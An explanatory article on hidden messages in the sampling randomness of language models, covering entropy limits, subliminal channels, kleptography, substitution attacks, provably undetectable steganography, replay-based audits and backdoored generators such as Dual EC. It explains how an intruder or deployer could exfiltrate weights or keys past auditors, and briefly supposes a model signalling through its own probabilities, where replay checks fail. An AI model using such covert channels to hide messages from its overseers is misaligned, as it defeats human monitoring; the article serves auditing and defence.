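# Hidden signals in the sampling randomness of AI models: what auditors can and cannot detect

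## How a language model chooses its words, and who could hide a message in the choice

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice is called *sampling*, and it is the main reason the same model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

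Whoever controls the random draw that picks each word could in principle steer it, so that a response reads normally but carries a hidden message for someone who knows what to look for. An intruder might carry stolen data out of a data centre this way, or a company might mark its customers' text without telling them. Whether an auditor would notice depends on how the draw works and how much of the system the auditor can inspect.

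### From scores to a token

At each step the model takes in the text so far and produces one number for every token it knows. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. These raw scores are *logits*. They can be any size, positive or negative, so the software has to convert them into probabilities that add up to 1, and it does so with a formula known as the softmax:

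> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the *temperature*, which the operator or the user sets.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky was" and there are only three possible next tokens: "grey", with a logit of 0.69, and "blue" and "dark", with logits of 0. At temperature 1, the formula gives "grey" a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "grey" to 2/3. Doubling it instead lowers that probability to about 0.41, with the other two at about 0.29 each. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding), so the choice is no longer random.

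Services usually also trim the list before the draw. They may keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k), or the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95 (top-p). Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Language models choose words partly by chance because greedy text, as Aboulalaâ explains, tends to be flat and to fall into loops. Sampling avoids this but makes the output much less predictable. A particular run of seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.45, comes up only about once in 270 draws, even if each was the most likely token at its step. So a reader who sees one response sees one of an enormous number that the model could just as properly have given.

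The software gets its random numbers from a *pseudorandom generator*, which expands a single starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that takes the seed and a counter for the token's position in the response, and returns the random number for that position. Given the same seed, the generator returns the same numbers again.

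Two methods of turning random numbers into a token are in common use. Aboulalaâ compares the *inverse probability transform* to a game of darts. Cut a line of length 1 into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. Throw a dart at a random point u on the line, and take the token whose piece it hits. As a formula:

> choose the first token j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ u

In the example, "grey" is assigned the range from 0 to 0.5, "blue" the range from 0.5 to 0.75, and "dark" the range from 0.75 to 1. If the random number is 0.62, the model picks "blue".

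The *Gumbel-max* method needs a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts each of these into a noise term, adds it to the token's score, and takes the highest total:

> choose the token i with the largest zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

If the three random numbers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise terms are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding these to the logits gives "grey" 0.50, "blue" 1.50 and "dark" 0.37, so "blue" wins despite having a lower logit than "grey". The double logarithm gives the noise a Gumbel distribution, which is the shape that makes each token win with its assigned probability. *FlashSampling* (2026), a paper on faster sampling, traces the result to Gumbel's work of 1954 and stresses that it involves no approximation.

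Over many draws, the two methods pick tokens with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from the text alone which one a service uses. Developers choose between them for engineering reasons. Gumbel-max suits graphics processors, which can handle all the tokens at once. According to Rinberg and colleagues, vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, uses Gumbel-max, while Ollama and Hugging Face's software use the inverse transform. To repeat a draw, an auditor has to know which method the service used.

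A draw can be repeated because the dart is separate from the model. The model sets the lengths of the pieces, while the dart, in Aboulalaâ's account, carries no information about language. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on generating alternative versions of student writing, uses this separation. Its method records the noise behind one text, changes the model's input, and runs the sampler again with the old noise. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the sampling step is deterministic once the seed is fixed. Somebody with the same model, settings and seed should get the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

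### How much a choice can carry

The room for a hidden message has a size, and the measure of it is *entropy*, in bits:

> H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. For a token with probability 1, it is 0. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the choice between "grey", "blue" and "dark" carries as much information, on average, as the answers to one and a half such questions. In this example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the sum to about 1.25 bits, and raising it to 2 increases the sum to about 1.56. Context changes it far more. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", where the model's probabilities concentrate on one token, with "The story begins with", where they spread over many.

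The entropy of a model's word choices limits how much hidden information they can carry. Rinberg and colleagues use Claude Shannon's theorem on data compression to show that no scheme can deliver its hidden messages without error if they hold more bits than the entropy of the texts that carry them. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) makes the same point about tampered encryption software. If the original program uses 10 bits of randomness to encrypt a message, the tampered version can reliably leak at most 10 bits with that message.

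The cap makes it very slow to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but does almost nothing to prevent the theft of an encryption key. A 500-token response with 1.5 bits of entropy per token could carry at most 750 bits, or about 94 bytes. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than ten billion such responses. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 171 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

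The cap also holds only if the sender wants the text to look statistically ordinary. Someone who ignored the model's probabilities and picked freely from 100,000 tokens could pass more than 16 bits per token, but the text would be gibberish and easy to spot.

### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described what became the standard scenario in the study of hidden messages. Two accomplices in a crime are about to go into separate cells. The warden lets them exchange letters, which his agents carry and he reads, because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners expect this, so they agree to write only if they can attach something to each letter that proves who wrote it. The warden accepts this authentication because he can still read every letter, but the prisoners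 can hide their escape plan in it.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how a letter can carry a hidden message if it has more than one valid coded form. The warden decodes the letter and finds only the agreed text, because the extra information lies in which valid form was sent. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel* because it is in plain view yet escapes detection. He showed that, under reasonable conditions, discovering that the channel exists could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

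The prison example came from a Cold War problem. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each answer from a silo needed a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could hide other messages.

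*Revisited: the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (Schmeh, 2018) describes the plan, in which trucks would shuttle between the sites, some carrying a missile and some a dummy load. Planners called this a shell game. A sealed unit at every site would report "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module of Soviet design. If that module could hide a site's identity in its answers, the shell game would be worthless. By this account, the National Security Agency thought the attack was sound in theory but easy to prevent, and the plan was later abandoned because of its cost.

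Some of this history is uncertain. One of Schmeh's readers objected that the SALT II treaty required no such cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons meant a different missile. In his 1985 paper, Simmons himself gives a treaty banning nuclear tests as the origin of the problem. In both accounts, one side's device sits on the other side's territory and sends messages that the host may read but not write.

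That structure has three roles. The *sender* hides a message, the *receiver* recovers it, and the *warden* watches the traffic and tries to tell whether it hides anything. With a language model, the response replaces the letter, and the draw of each token replaces the choice among valid forms. The receiver can be anyone who sees the text, such as a customer with an ordinary account. The warden is the auditor, who could face much more hidden data than Simmons's warden did. Simmons wrote in 1998 that signatures had gone from hiding a couple of bits to hiding perhaps a couple of hundred. The imaginary 500-token response above has room for 750 bits, and a busy service sends out many responses.

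The terms for hidden signals overlap, and writers do not always distinguish them. A *covert channel* is any path for information that a system's designers did not intend as one. In the classic examples, programs exchange no messages; one makes the computer busy or idle, and another detects the change. A *subliminal channel* is narrower. It carries information within a legitimate communication, through choices that the rules of that communication leave free. This term fits sampling best. *Steganography* is the general craft of hiding a message's existence inside innocent-looking content, such as the pixels of a photograph or the wording of a letter.

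A *watermark* is a keyed signal placed in generated text so that its origin can be recognised later. Rinberg and colleagues put watermarks and steganography on one spectrum, since a watermark is in effect a one-bit hidden message, either present or absent. In practice, they differ mostly in robustness. A watermark should survive some editing, which limits how much information it can carry. Even the highest-throughput watermarking schemes embed about one bit per block of text, and a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy, or about 85 tokens at 1.5 bits each. Steganography for language models can assume that nobody edits the text in transit, and it can use nearly all of the entropy. Someone who controls the random draw can therefore use it to add an openly announced watermark or to leak information secretly at a far higher rate.

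### Who might be sending

The most powerful sender is the *deployer*, the company or person that runs the model. The deployer holds and can alter the weights, the sampling software, the seeds and the logs. A warden who suspects the deployer must be an outsider, such as a customer or a regulator, and must rely on whatever the deployer provides.

An *intruder on the server* is in a weaker position. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over the machine that runs the model and wants to get the weights out. They assume a worst case in which the intruder can change every outgoing response, and an accomplice outside can pose as a user, write the prompts, and set the temperature and even the seed. Responses are useful for smuggling out the weights because a provider cannot shut them off, and data centres often pass hundreds of gigabytes a day in normal operation. But here the deployer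 is the warden, and has a trusted copy of the model on a separate machine and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. These defences help only if the intruder has not reached the second machine or the log, which the scheme assumes.

The *model itself* is a different sort of sender. It sets the probabilities, but it does not normally choose the random numbers. In terms of the darts, it cuts the line and somebody else throws. A model could still favour certain words in a way that meant something to a receiver, but the signal would then sit in the probabilities and not in the draw. This makes a large difference to the warden. If an intruder tampers with the draw, a trusted copy of the model will disagree with the tokens that went out. If the signal comes from the model's own weights, the trusted copy has the same weights, computes the same probabilities and agrees with every token. Rinberg and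 colleagues say outright that their scheme offers no defence when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. (A model that gained control of the server's software could of course interfere with the draw too, and would then count as an intruder.)

### What the auditor can see

How much a warden can find out depends heavily on access, and it helps to fix four levels of it.

An auditor with *text only* sees what any customer sees, but can still run tests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, whose method Karvonen and colleagues review, collect responses from the service and from a source they trust, then test whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. This can reveal that a service has swapped in another model. It is much less useful for detecting a message that doesn't change the distribution, and cryptographers have proved that such messages can exist.

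With *text plus model*, the auditor also has a copy of the weights and can work out how probable each token was. A test by Zhu and colleagues, in the same review, takes one response to a prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, and checks whether the service's tokens rank where honest sampling would put them. A cruder test averages how surprising the tokens are. Either test may catch a careless sender, whose text drifts away from the model's usual output. But in the example, the auditor learns only that "blue" had a one in four chance, and can't tell from that whether it came up by luck or because somebody wanted it to.

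An auditor who has the *text, model and seed* can settle that question with a *replay check*, which means recomputing the response on a trusted copy of the model with the recorded seed and comparing the tokens. The seed puts the dart at 0.62, so the token had to be "blue", and "grey" would need explaining. For this auditor, the entropy of the choice falls from 1.5 bits to almost zero, and the room for a hidden message shrinks with it. Rinberg and colleagues have the provider log the seed with every prompt and response, and vLLM already accepts a seed as a standard setting, but an outside customer can get the seed only if the provider cooperates.

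Customers of openly available models can partly get around this by requesting responses at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, and comparing them with the output of their own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several companies that host Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is useful for detecting the wrong model or a faulty installation, but it cannot reveal much about tampering with the random draw, since the model makes no such draw at temperature zero.

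The last level is *control over how the seed is made*. A replay check confirms that the tokens follow from the seed, but it does not show where the seed came from, and a deliberately chosen seed replays as cleanly as a random one. The auditor therefore has to generate the seed or be able to verify that nobody chose it. The operator has to build this in beforehand, because inspecting a log later cannot establish how the seed was made. Who else knows the seed also matters. Rinberg and colleagues analyse one version of the contest in which the receiver knows the seed and another in which a secure process generates it and the receiver never learns it. In the second version, with some further conditions on the seed's length and how the server expands it, they can prove considerably tighter limits on how much information can leak.

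## What proofs say about an auditor who sees only the outputs

An auditor who sees only a service's responses can compare them with honest ones, and may have a copy of the model to help. Cryptographers have studied the same problem in encryption software since the 1990s. They have proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no practical test of the outputs can reveal a carefully hidden message. These conditions matter because an auditor may be able to break one of them.

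### Kleptography and substitution attacks

In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how the maker of a sealed encryption device could have it leak its owner's secrets. The owner can only feed the device inputs and examine its outputs, which look just like those of a device that hasn't been tampered with. Young and Yung soon named this field *kleptography*, the study of tampering with cryptographic software so that it leaks secrets only to the tamperer. They gave the device a key that can encrypt the leaked secrets but cannot decrypt them, so an engineer who took the device apart might discover the tampering but could not read the leaks.

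Some cryptographers thought this far-fetched until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In response, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, formally modeled what they called an *algorithm substitution attack*. In this attack, someone replaces an honest encryption program, such as one in a web browser, with one whose outputs look the same but leak information to the holder of a secret key. They studied whether users could detect the replacement, and offered no evidence that anyone was doing this.

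Bellare and colleagues model symmetric encryption, in which the sender and the receiver share a key. The sender's program turns a message into a *ciphertext*, and the receiver's software turns it back. The attacker replaces the sender's program with one that contains another key, which the users do not have. Bellare and colleagues require the receiver's ordinary software to decrypt all the replacement's ciphertexts correctly, since users would soon notice a program that garbled messages.

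They then define two tests, both of them guessing games. A coin flip decides whether a black box contains the honest program or the tampered one. The player submits messages, studies the ciphertexts and guesses which program is inside. The player's score is the *advantage*:

> advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

Blind guessing scores 0, and a player who is always right scores 1.

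In the *detection* test, the player represents the users and knows their encryption keys but not the attacker's key. If no practical player can score more than a negligible amount, the tampering is undetectable, and the users could discover it only by examining the program itself. In the *surveillance* test, the player is the attacker, who has the attacker's key but not the users' keys. An encryption scheme resists substitution if the attacker scores close to 0 on this test, whatever the replacement program does. This standard is strict, because a scheme fails if the attacker can tell that the program has been tampered with, even without being able to read any messages.

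### The danger of choice

An attacker wants to score 1 on surveillance while the users score 0 on detection. Bellare and colleagues proved that this is possible against a large class of encryption schemes in common use, those that are randomised and stateless. A randomised scheme makes a random choice each time it encrypts, so encrypting the same message again gives a different ciphertext. A stateless scheme stores nothing between messages.

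The attack needs surprisingly little randomness. If the program makes its choice with r random bits, a tester who examines q ciphertexts has an advantage of at most

> q / 2^(2^r)

plus the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography that protects the leak. With 7 random bits, the denominator is 2¹²⁸, so a tester who examined a trillion ciphertexts would have an advantage below 10⁻²⁶. Meanwhile, the attacker recovers a user's entire key after about as many messages as the key has bits. (The proof assumes that different random choices lead to different ciphertexts, as they do in most schemes of this type.)

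The tampered program favours some ciphertexts over others, but the attacker's key determines which ones. Without the key, the favoured ciphertexts look like a random selection, so a tester has no pattern to look for.

Bellare and colleagues call the underlying weakness the danger of choice. A standard may require a program to pick a 128-bit starting value at random, but nobody can tell from the outputs whether it did. The same is true of padding, the filler that some schemes add to a message, if the program can choose how much to add. Similarly, a company that runs a language model can promise to sample honestly from the model's probabilities, but its customers can't confirm this by reading the text.

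The remedy is to leave the program no choice of ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues require *unique ciphertexts*, meaning that for any key, message and point in the conversation, the receiver accepts at most one ciphertext as a valid encryption of that message. They proved that the attacker's surveillance advantage against such a scheme is exactly zero. Making the program deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, is not enough, because the receiver's software might accept other ciphertexts and a tampered program could send one of those. The scheme also has to keep a state, such as a count of messages sent, because a deterministic program with no memory would encrypt repeated messages identically and so reveal the repetition.

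This also closes the channel that Simmons found in digital signatures, which required a message to have more than one valid coded form. Berndt and Liśkiewicz describe a 2015 result by Ateniese, Magri and Venturi that signature schemes with only one valid signature per message resist substitution, as long as the tampered program must always produce valid signatures.

Ordinary text has no such protection. At temperature zero, an honest model has one correct response to a prompt, apart from numerical noise. But a reader would accept thousands of others, and no software at the receiving end rejects a plausible sentence because it differs from the correct one. To catch the difference, somebody has to recompute the response and compare.

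### An objection about rare errors

Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering objected to the guarantee for unique ciphertexts because it assumes that the tampered program's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. A real attacker could accept decryption errors so rare that no user would ever encounter one.

Degabriele and his colleagues showed that every practical encryption scheme, including the deterministic ones, becomes vulnerable once the rules allow decryption failures. The tampered program can behave honestly on all inputs except a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random 128-bit string, a tester who tries a trillion inputs has less than one chance in 10²⁶ of hitting it. The attacker knows the trigger and only needs to get the program to receive it as input. The 2014 model excludes this attack only because the ciphertext for the trigger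 would fail to decrypt.

They solve this by testing the real traffic afterwards instead of testing the program in advance. The detector receives the user's key and the messages and ciphertexts from an actual session. For schemes with unique ciphertexts, they proved that some detector always does at least as well as the attacker, so the attacker cannot gain information without a matching risk of discovery.

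This objection also applies to AI services. An auditor who sends test prompts to a service may find nothing wrong, because an intruder and an accomplice could agree on a prompt that no auditor would think to type. An auditor who checks a log of real conversations avoids this problem if the log is complete.

Neither model covers every way to leak information. Bellare and colleagues exclude timing, for example, but a program that generated all its ciphertexts honestly could still leak a key by varying the delays between them. A service that sends its text token by token could do the same, and Rinberg and colleagues also assume that their attacker has no such side channel.

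### Hidden messages in any kind of traffic

An earlier, more general result comes from *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), in which Hopper, Langford and von Ahn asked when Simmons's prisoners could hide a message so well that no efficient warden would notice it.

The proofs model innocent communication as a *channel*, which assigns a probability to every possible next message given everything sent so far. A language model does the same for tokens. The auditor, called the warden, first draws any number of honest samples from the channel. It then receives messages from a source that is either honest or hiding something, and must decide which.

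The 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, assumes an even stronger warden. This warden knows the hiding method and the history of the conversation, can look up the probability of any message, and chooses the secrets that the sender will hide. It lacks only the key that the sender and the receiver share. In the terms used for language models, it has text plus model.

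Even so, Hopper and colleagues proved that if *one-way functions* exist, there is a hiding method that defeats every efficient warden on every sufficiently unpredictable channel. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. The 2009 version also presents their existence as a necessary condition. Berndt and Liśkiewicz disagreed in *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions* (2016) and presented an unconditionally secure system. Either way, an auditor can't expect to benefit if one-way functions turn out not to exist, since that would create much larger security problems.

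"Sufficiently unpredictable" has a precise meaning, which uses a stricter measure than ordinary entropy. *Min-entropy* depends only on the most likely outcome:

> H∞ = −log₂ (probability of the most likely outcome)

For the choice between "grey", "blue" and "dark", with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the min-entropy is 1 bit and the ordinary entropy is 1.5 bits. The gap is much wider if one token has a probability of 1/2 and 1,024 others share the remaining half equally. The ordinary entropy is then 6 bits, but the min-entropy is still 1 bit, because it depends only on the probability of the most likely token.

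The 2002 proof requires more than 1 bit of min-entropy in every block of the channel, where a block can be any fixed length. A single choice between "grey", "blue" and "dark" has exactly 1 bit, which is not enough, but two such choices in a row have 2 bits and pass. The 2009 version requires only some minimum unpredictability in every stretch of a certain length. A few nearly certain words therefore don't protect a text from hidden signals, as long as less certain ones keep appearing.

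A warden could also interfere with the messages. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random, in case they carried a code. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive this kind of warden if there is a limit on how much the warden may change. An AI service could interfere in a similar way by having another program reword each response before it goes out. This isn't guaranteed to remove a hidden message if the rewording is light, and heavy rewording would alter what customers are paying for.

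### Two problems that turned out to be one

In a 2017 paper, Berndt and Liśkiewicz treated an encryption program as a channel whose messages are ciphertexts. They proved that an undetectable and reliable substitution attack on the program exists if and only if there is a secure and reliable way to hide messages (steganography) on that channel. Converting one into the other keeps the hidden message as hard to detect and as easy to read.

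This equivalence let them extend the results beyond encryption to any randomised program that holds a secret, takes inputs and produces outputs. They prove that an attacker can undetectably subvert such a program if its outputs have enough min-entropy. They do not discuss language models, but a service that turns prompts into sampled responses fits the description.

How much is enough depends on the size of the secret. In their bound on a tester's advantage, the term that depends on entropy grows in proportion to

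> m⁴ × 2^(−H∞)

where m is the number of bits in the secret and H∞ is the min-entropy of each output. For a 256-bit encryption key, m⁴ is 2³². If each output has 100 bits of min-entropy, the product is 2⁻⁶⁸, which is negligible. With 20 bits it is 2¹², and since no advantage can exceed 1, the bound is then useless. That doesn't mean a tester would succeed against short outputs, only that this particular proof no longer rules it out.

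Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that every substitution attack on a deterministic program is, by contrast, detectable. Such a program has only one correct output for each input, so a hidden message has to change some output, and a tester who knows the correct one will see the change. This assumes that the tester can work out the correct output, which a customer who has only the text can't do, even if the program was deterministic.

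Berndt and Liśkiewicz's last theorem limits the speed of *universal* attacks, which must work on any encryption program even though the attacker doesn't know its internal design and can only run it and look at the results. Almost all the attacks known in 2017 were of this type. The theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist, no universal attack can carry more than on the order of log κ bits per output, where κ is the *security parameter*, roughly the length of the secret keys in bits. For κ = 256, log₂ κ is 8, but this is only a rough scale because the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

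The log κ limit gives an auditor little reassurance, because it assumes that the sender treats the model as a closed box. Somebody who controls a model server doesn't need to, since the server computes the probability of every token anyway. If the limit did apply to language models, leaking a terabyte of model weights at 8 bits per response would take about a trillion responses, around a hundred times more than at 750 bits per response.

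### The entropy ceiling

An attacker cannot reliably hide more bits in a text than the text's entropy, however much the attacker knows about the program. Rinberg and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Shannon showed that data cannot be compressed, on average, to fewer bits than its entropy. Suppose a text with 750 bits of entropy could reliably carry a random 1,000-bit message. Then anyone could compress the message to about 750 bits by hiding it in a text and compressing the text, which Shannon showed is impossible.

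A sender might hope to beat the ceiling by accepting some errors, but this hardly helps. Another theorem in the same paper gives the minimum number of uses of a channel needed to send a random secret:

> n ≥ (log₂ q − h(ε) − ε log₂(q − 1)) / C

Here q is the number of possible secrets, ε is the allowed chance of error, h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, and C is the number of bits the channel can carry per use. For a 256-bit key with a 1% chance of error, the numerator is about 253 bits. At 1.5 bits per token, the sender would need at least 169 tokens, compared with 171 if no error were allowed.

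Rinberg and colleagues also restate the 2002 result to show that a sender can hide a message almost as long as the min-entropy of the response, with a small deduction that depends on how reliable the message has to be. For any efficient test that wrongly flags a fraction α of honest responses, there is a method of hiding such a message that the test catches with probability at most α + δ, where δ is the negligible chance of breaking the underlying cryptography. A test that flags 1% of honest responses would catch at most about 1% of the responses with hidden messages, so a flag would not be evidence of a hidden message.

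If every token in a 500-token response is like the choice between "grey", "blue" and "dark", the response has 500 bits of min-entropy and 750 bits of ordinary entropy. These two theorems imply that a sender could hide somewhat less than 500 bits without detection, but could not reliably hide more than 750.

The theorem behind the lower figure allows the hiding method to be inefficient, perhaps too slow for anybody to use. The original methods of Hopper and colleagues run quickly but hide at most one bit per block. These limits offer an auditor little reassurance, because Rinberg and colleagues report that methods designed for language models can use nearly all of the entropy.

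### Whether the conditions hold for generated text

The proofs assume that the sender and receiver share a secret key that the auditor lacks. An intruder with an outside accomplice can easily arrange this, and a company that runs its own model can do so even more easily. But a shared key isn't essential. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) sets out a model similar to that of the 2002 work for senders and receivers who don't share one.

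A shared key is also a risk to the sender because it has to be on the server. An investigator who found it could play the attacker's role in the surveillance test and read everything. Kleptography uses a public key on the server, which can encrypt the leaks but not decrypt them. An investigator who found that key could establish that the program was tampered with but couldn't read the leaks. (The trapdoors that cryptographers have studied in random number generators rely on the same separation between public and secret keys.) In both cases the investigator needs access to the server, which an auditor who sees only the outputs doesn't have.

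The entropy condition is also easy to meet. Seven consecutive tokens, each with a top probability of 0.45, have about 8 bits of min-entropy. Some responses have much less, such as a one-word answer to a factual question, but an accomplice who writes the prompts would presumably ask for a long story. The operator could remove nearly all the entropy by forcing the temperature to zero, but the text would be flatter.

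Hopper and colleagues worried more about the requirement that the sender be able to draw honest samples from the channel at will, going back to an earlier point and drawing again if necessary. They call this the weakest point of their constructions, because a human letter writer can't produce independent versions of the same letter on demand, and a real warden would exploit the difference. A language model meets this requirement because it can compute explicit probabilities for what comes next after any text, as many times as the operator asks. Generated text therefore suits the theorem better than the prisoners' letters did.

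The theorems concern *efficient* testers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try in practice. More data or a better statistical test would not help, because the proofs already cover all efficient tests, including ones not yet invented. Such tests take little computation and can still catch careless senders, but a clean result can't show that nothing is hidden.

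None of these testers sees the random numbers behind an output. The users in the detection test have the encryption keys, and the 2009 warden knows the probability of every message, but both have to judge whether an output is plausible without knowing which output the honest program would have produced that time. If an auditor can replay the response with its seed, the program is deterministic apart from numerical noise, so the theorem that favours the tester applies instead of the one that favours the sender. The only dangerous choice left is the choice of seed.

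The entropy ceiling still applies after a replay, but to far fewer texts. Rinberg and colleagues prove that if only N different responses would pass the check for a given prompt and seed, they can stand for at most N messages, so an attacker sending n random bits succeeds with a probability of at most N/2ⁿ. Suppose numerical noise leaves 1,024 acceptable versions of a response. A 10-bit message might then get through every time, but a 20-bit message would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The same 500-token response had room for hundreds of hidden bits when the auditor could see only the text and the model.

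## What proofs say about random number generators with a secret trapdoor

A replay check confirms that the recorded seed produces the recorded random numbers. It would still pass if the pseudorandom generator had a flaw that let somebody predict those numbers without the seed. Cryptographers call such a flaw a backdoor if it is deliberate, and they have worked out how well a designer can hide one.

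An engineer could discover a substitution attack by comparing the program's code with the published specification. A *backdoored generator* follows its specification exactly, because the flaw is in the specification. According to *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016), a backdoor in a standard is harder to introduce and conceal than a replacement for a single program, but it affects every product that implements the standard correctly.

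### Public parameters and a hidden trapdoor

*A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2015) gave the definition that later work has used. The designer runs a setup program, which chooses public parameters for everyone to use. The generator takes these parameters and its current *state* (its internal memory, which starts as the seed) and produces an output and a new state. In a backdoored generator, the setup program also produces a secret trapdoor, which the designer keeps.

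The outputs must look random to outsiders, who know the parameters but not the trapdoor. More exactly, no test that runs for time t on q outputs may distinguish them from truly random strings with an advantage above some small δ. The definition also assumes that users pick the seed honestly and at random, and that the saboteur never sees it, so a good seed does not protect against a backdoor.

Dodis and colleagues describe three things that a trapdoor might allow, each as a game for its holder:

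- **Telling outputs from random.** The holder receives either q outputs or q random strings and has to say which.
- **Predicting future outputs.** The holder receives q outputs and has to recover the generator's current state, which determines everything the generator will produce from then on.
- **Recovering other outputs.** The holder receives a single output and has to compute another one from the same sequence, earlier or later.

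Telling a generator's outputs from random is the least useful of these abilities to a spy, but a defence has to prevent even that. Dodis and colleagues try to build backdoored generators that reveal the state or other outputs, but they count a defence as a failure if the trapdoor holder can merely tell the outputs from random.

Umesh and Vijay Vazirani described a generator with a trapdoor in 1983, before people worried about sabotage. They presented it as a useful component for cryptographic protocols.

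### Dual EC with two points

The best-known example is Dual EC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once recommended and withdrew in 2014. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) simplifies it to a few lines of algebra.

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from P and sP.

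The public parameters are two points, P and Q. From a secret seed s, the simplified generator computes two more:

> X = sP and Y = sQ

X and Y look like two unrelated random points to anyone who knows only P and Q. Cryptographers can prove this from decisional Diffie-Hellman, a widely believed assumption about elliptic curves.

Now suppose the designer did not choose Q independently, but picked a secret number d and set Q = dP. Then

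> Y = sQ = s(dP) = d(sP) = dX

Someone who knows d and sees X can multiply the two to get Y without learning the seed. This works because multiplying P by s and d in either order adds P to itself s × d times.

The same algebra works with ordinary numbers on a clock with 101 hours. If P is 7 and d is 5, then Q is 35. A seed of 9 gives X = 63 and Y = 315, which is 12 after three full turns of the clock. Multiplying X by d also gives 315, which is again 12 on the clock. Anyone could work out d from P and Q by simple arithmetic on a clock, but this is impractical on a suitable elliptic curve.

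Examining the two points does not help an auditor either. If the designer picks d at random, dP has exactly the same distribution as an honestly chosen Q. Even when the points are chosen honestly, Q equals dP for some number d, and the generator is safe only if nobody knows d. Evidence that nobody knows it has to come from how the designer chose the points.

The full generator repeats this step many times. Each time, it outputs X with 16 bits removed and uses Y to form the next state. (The standard swaps the roles of P and Q, which doesn't affect the argument.) Because only 16 bits are missing, the trapdoor holder has at most 65,536 candidates for X. The holder multiplies each by d, checks which result correctly predicts the next output, and can then compute every later output. The holder cannot recover earlier outputs, because that would require working backwards from sP to s.

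Dual EC's output is not particularly hard to tell apart from random bits. Dodis and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in which someone without the trapdoor can do this with an advantage of about 1/100, using a single output and only about 65,000 steps. Removing more bits from each output would make it look more random, but each extra bit removed would double the trapdoor holder's work. If every backdoor involved this trade-off, an auditor with enough data could hope to find one by statistics alone.

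### Why statistical tests cannot find a good backdoor

The compromise is unnecessary. Dodis and colleagues proved that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look like random bits. As in kleptography, the public key only encrypts, and decryption requires a separate private key.

One half of the proof builds a generator from an encryption scheme. The generator's outputs are ciphertexts, which look like random bits to outsiders, but anyone with the private key can use them to recover the generator's next state. Dual EC follows this design using ElGamal encryption, except that it also removes some bits from its output.

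The other half turns a generator into encryption. The sender encodes a secret 1 as some of the generator's outputs and a 0 as truly random bits. Only the trapdoor holder can tell the two apart. The holder may sometimes guess wrong, but cryptographers have a standard way to reduce such errors.

Suitable encryption schemes exist, including several based on elliptic curves, so a saboteur can build a generator without Dual EC's biases. Any efficient statistical test that exposed the generator would also break the encryption scheme behind it.

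Real test suites fall far short of that theoretical limit. A well-known set of 15 tests from NIST typically examines a million bits and returns a pass or a fail for each test. Many people used the suite to certify generators, even though NIST (2010) warned that no set of statistical tests could do so and that testing was no substitute for cryptanalysis, the study of how to break a design.

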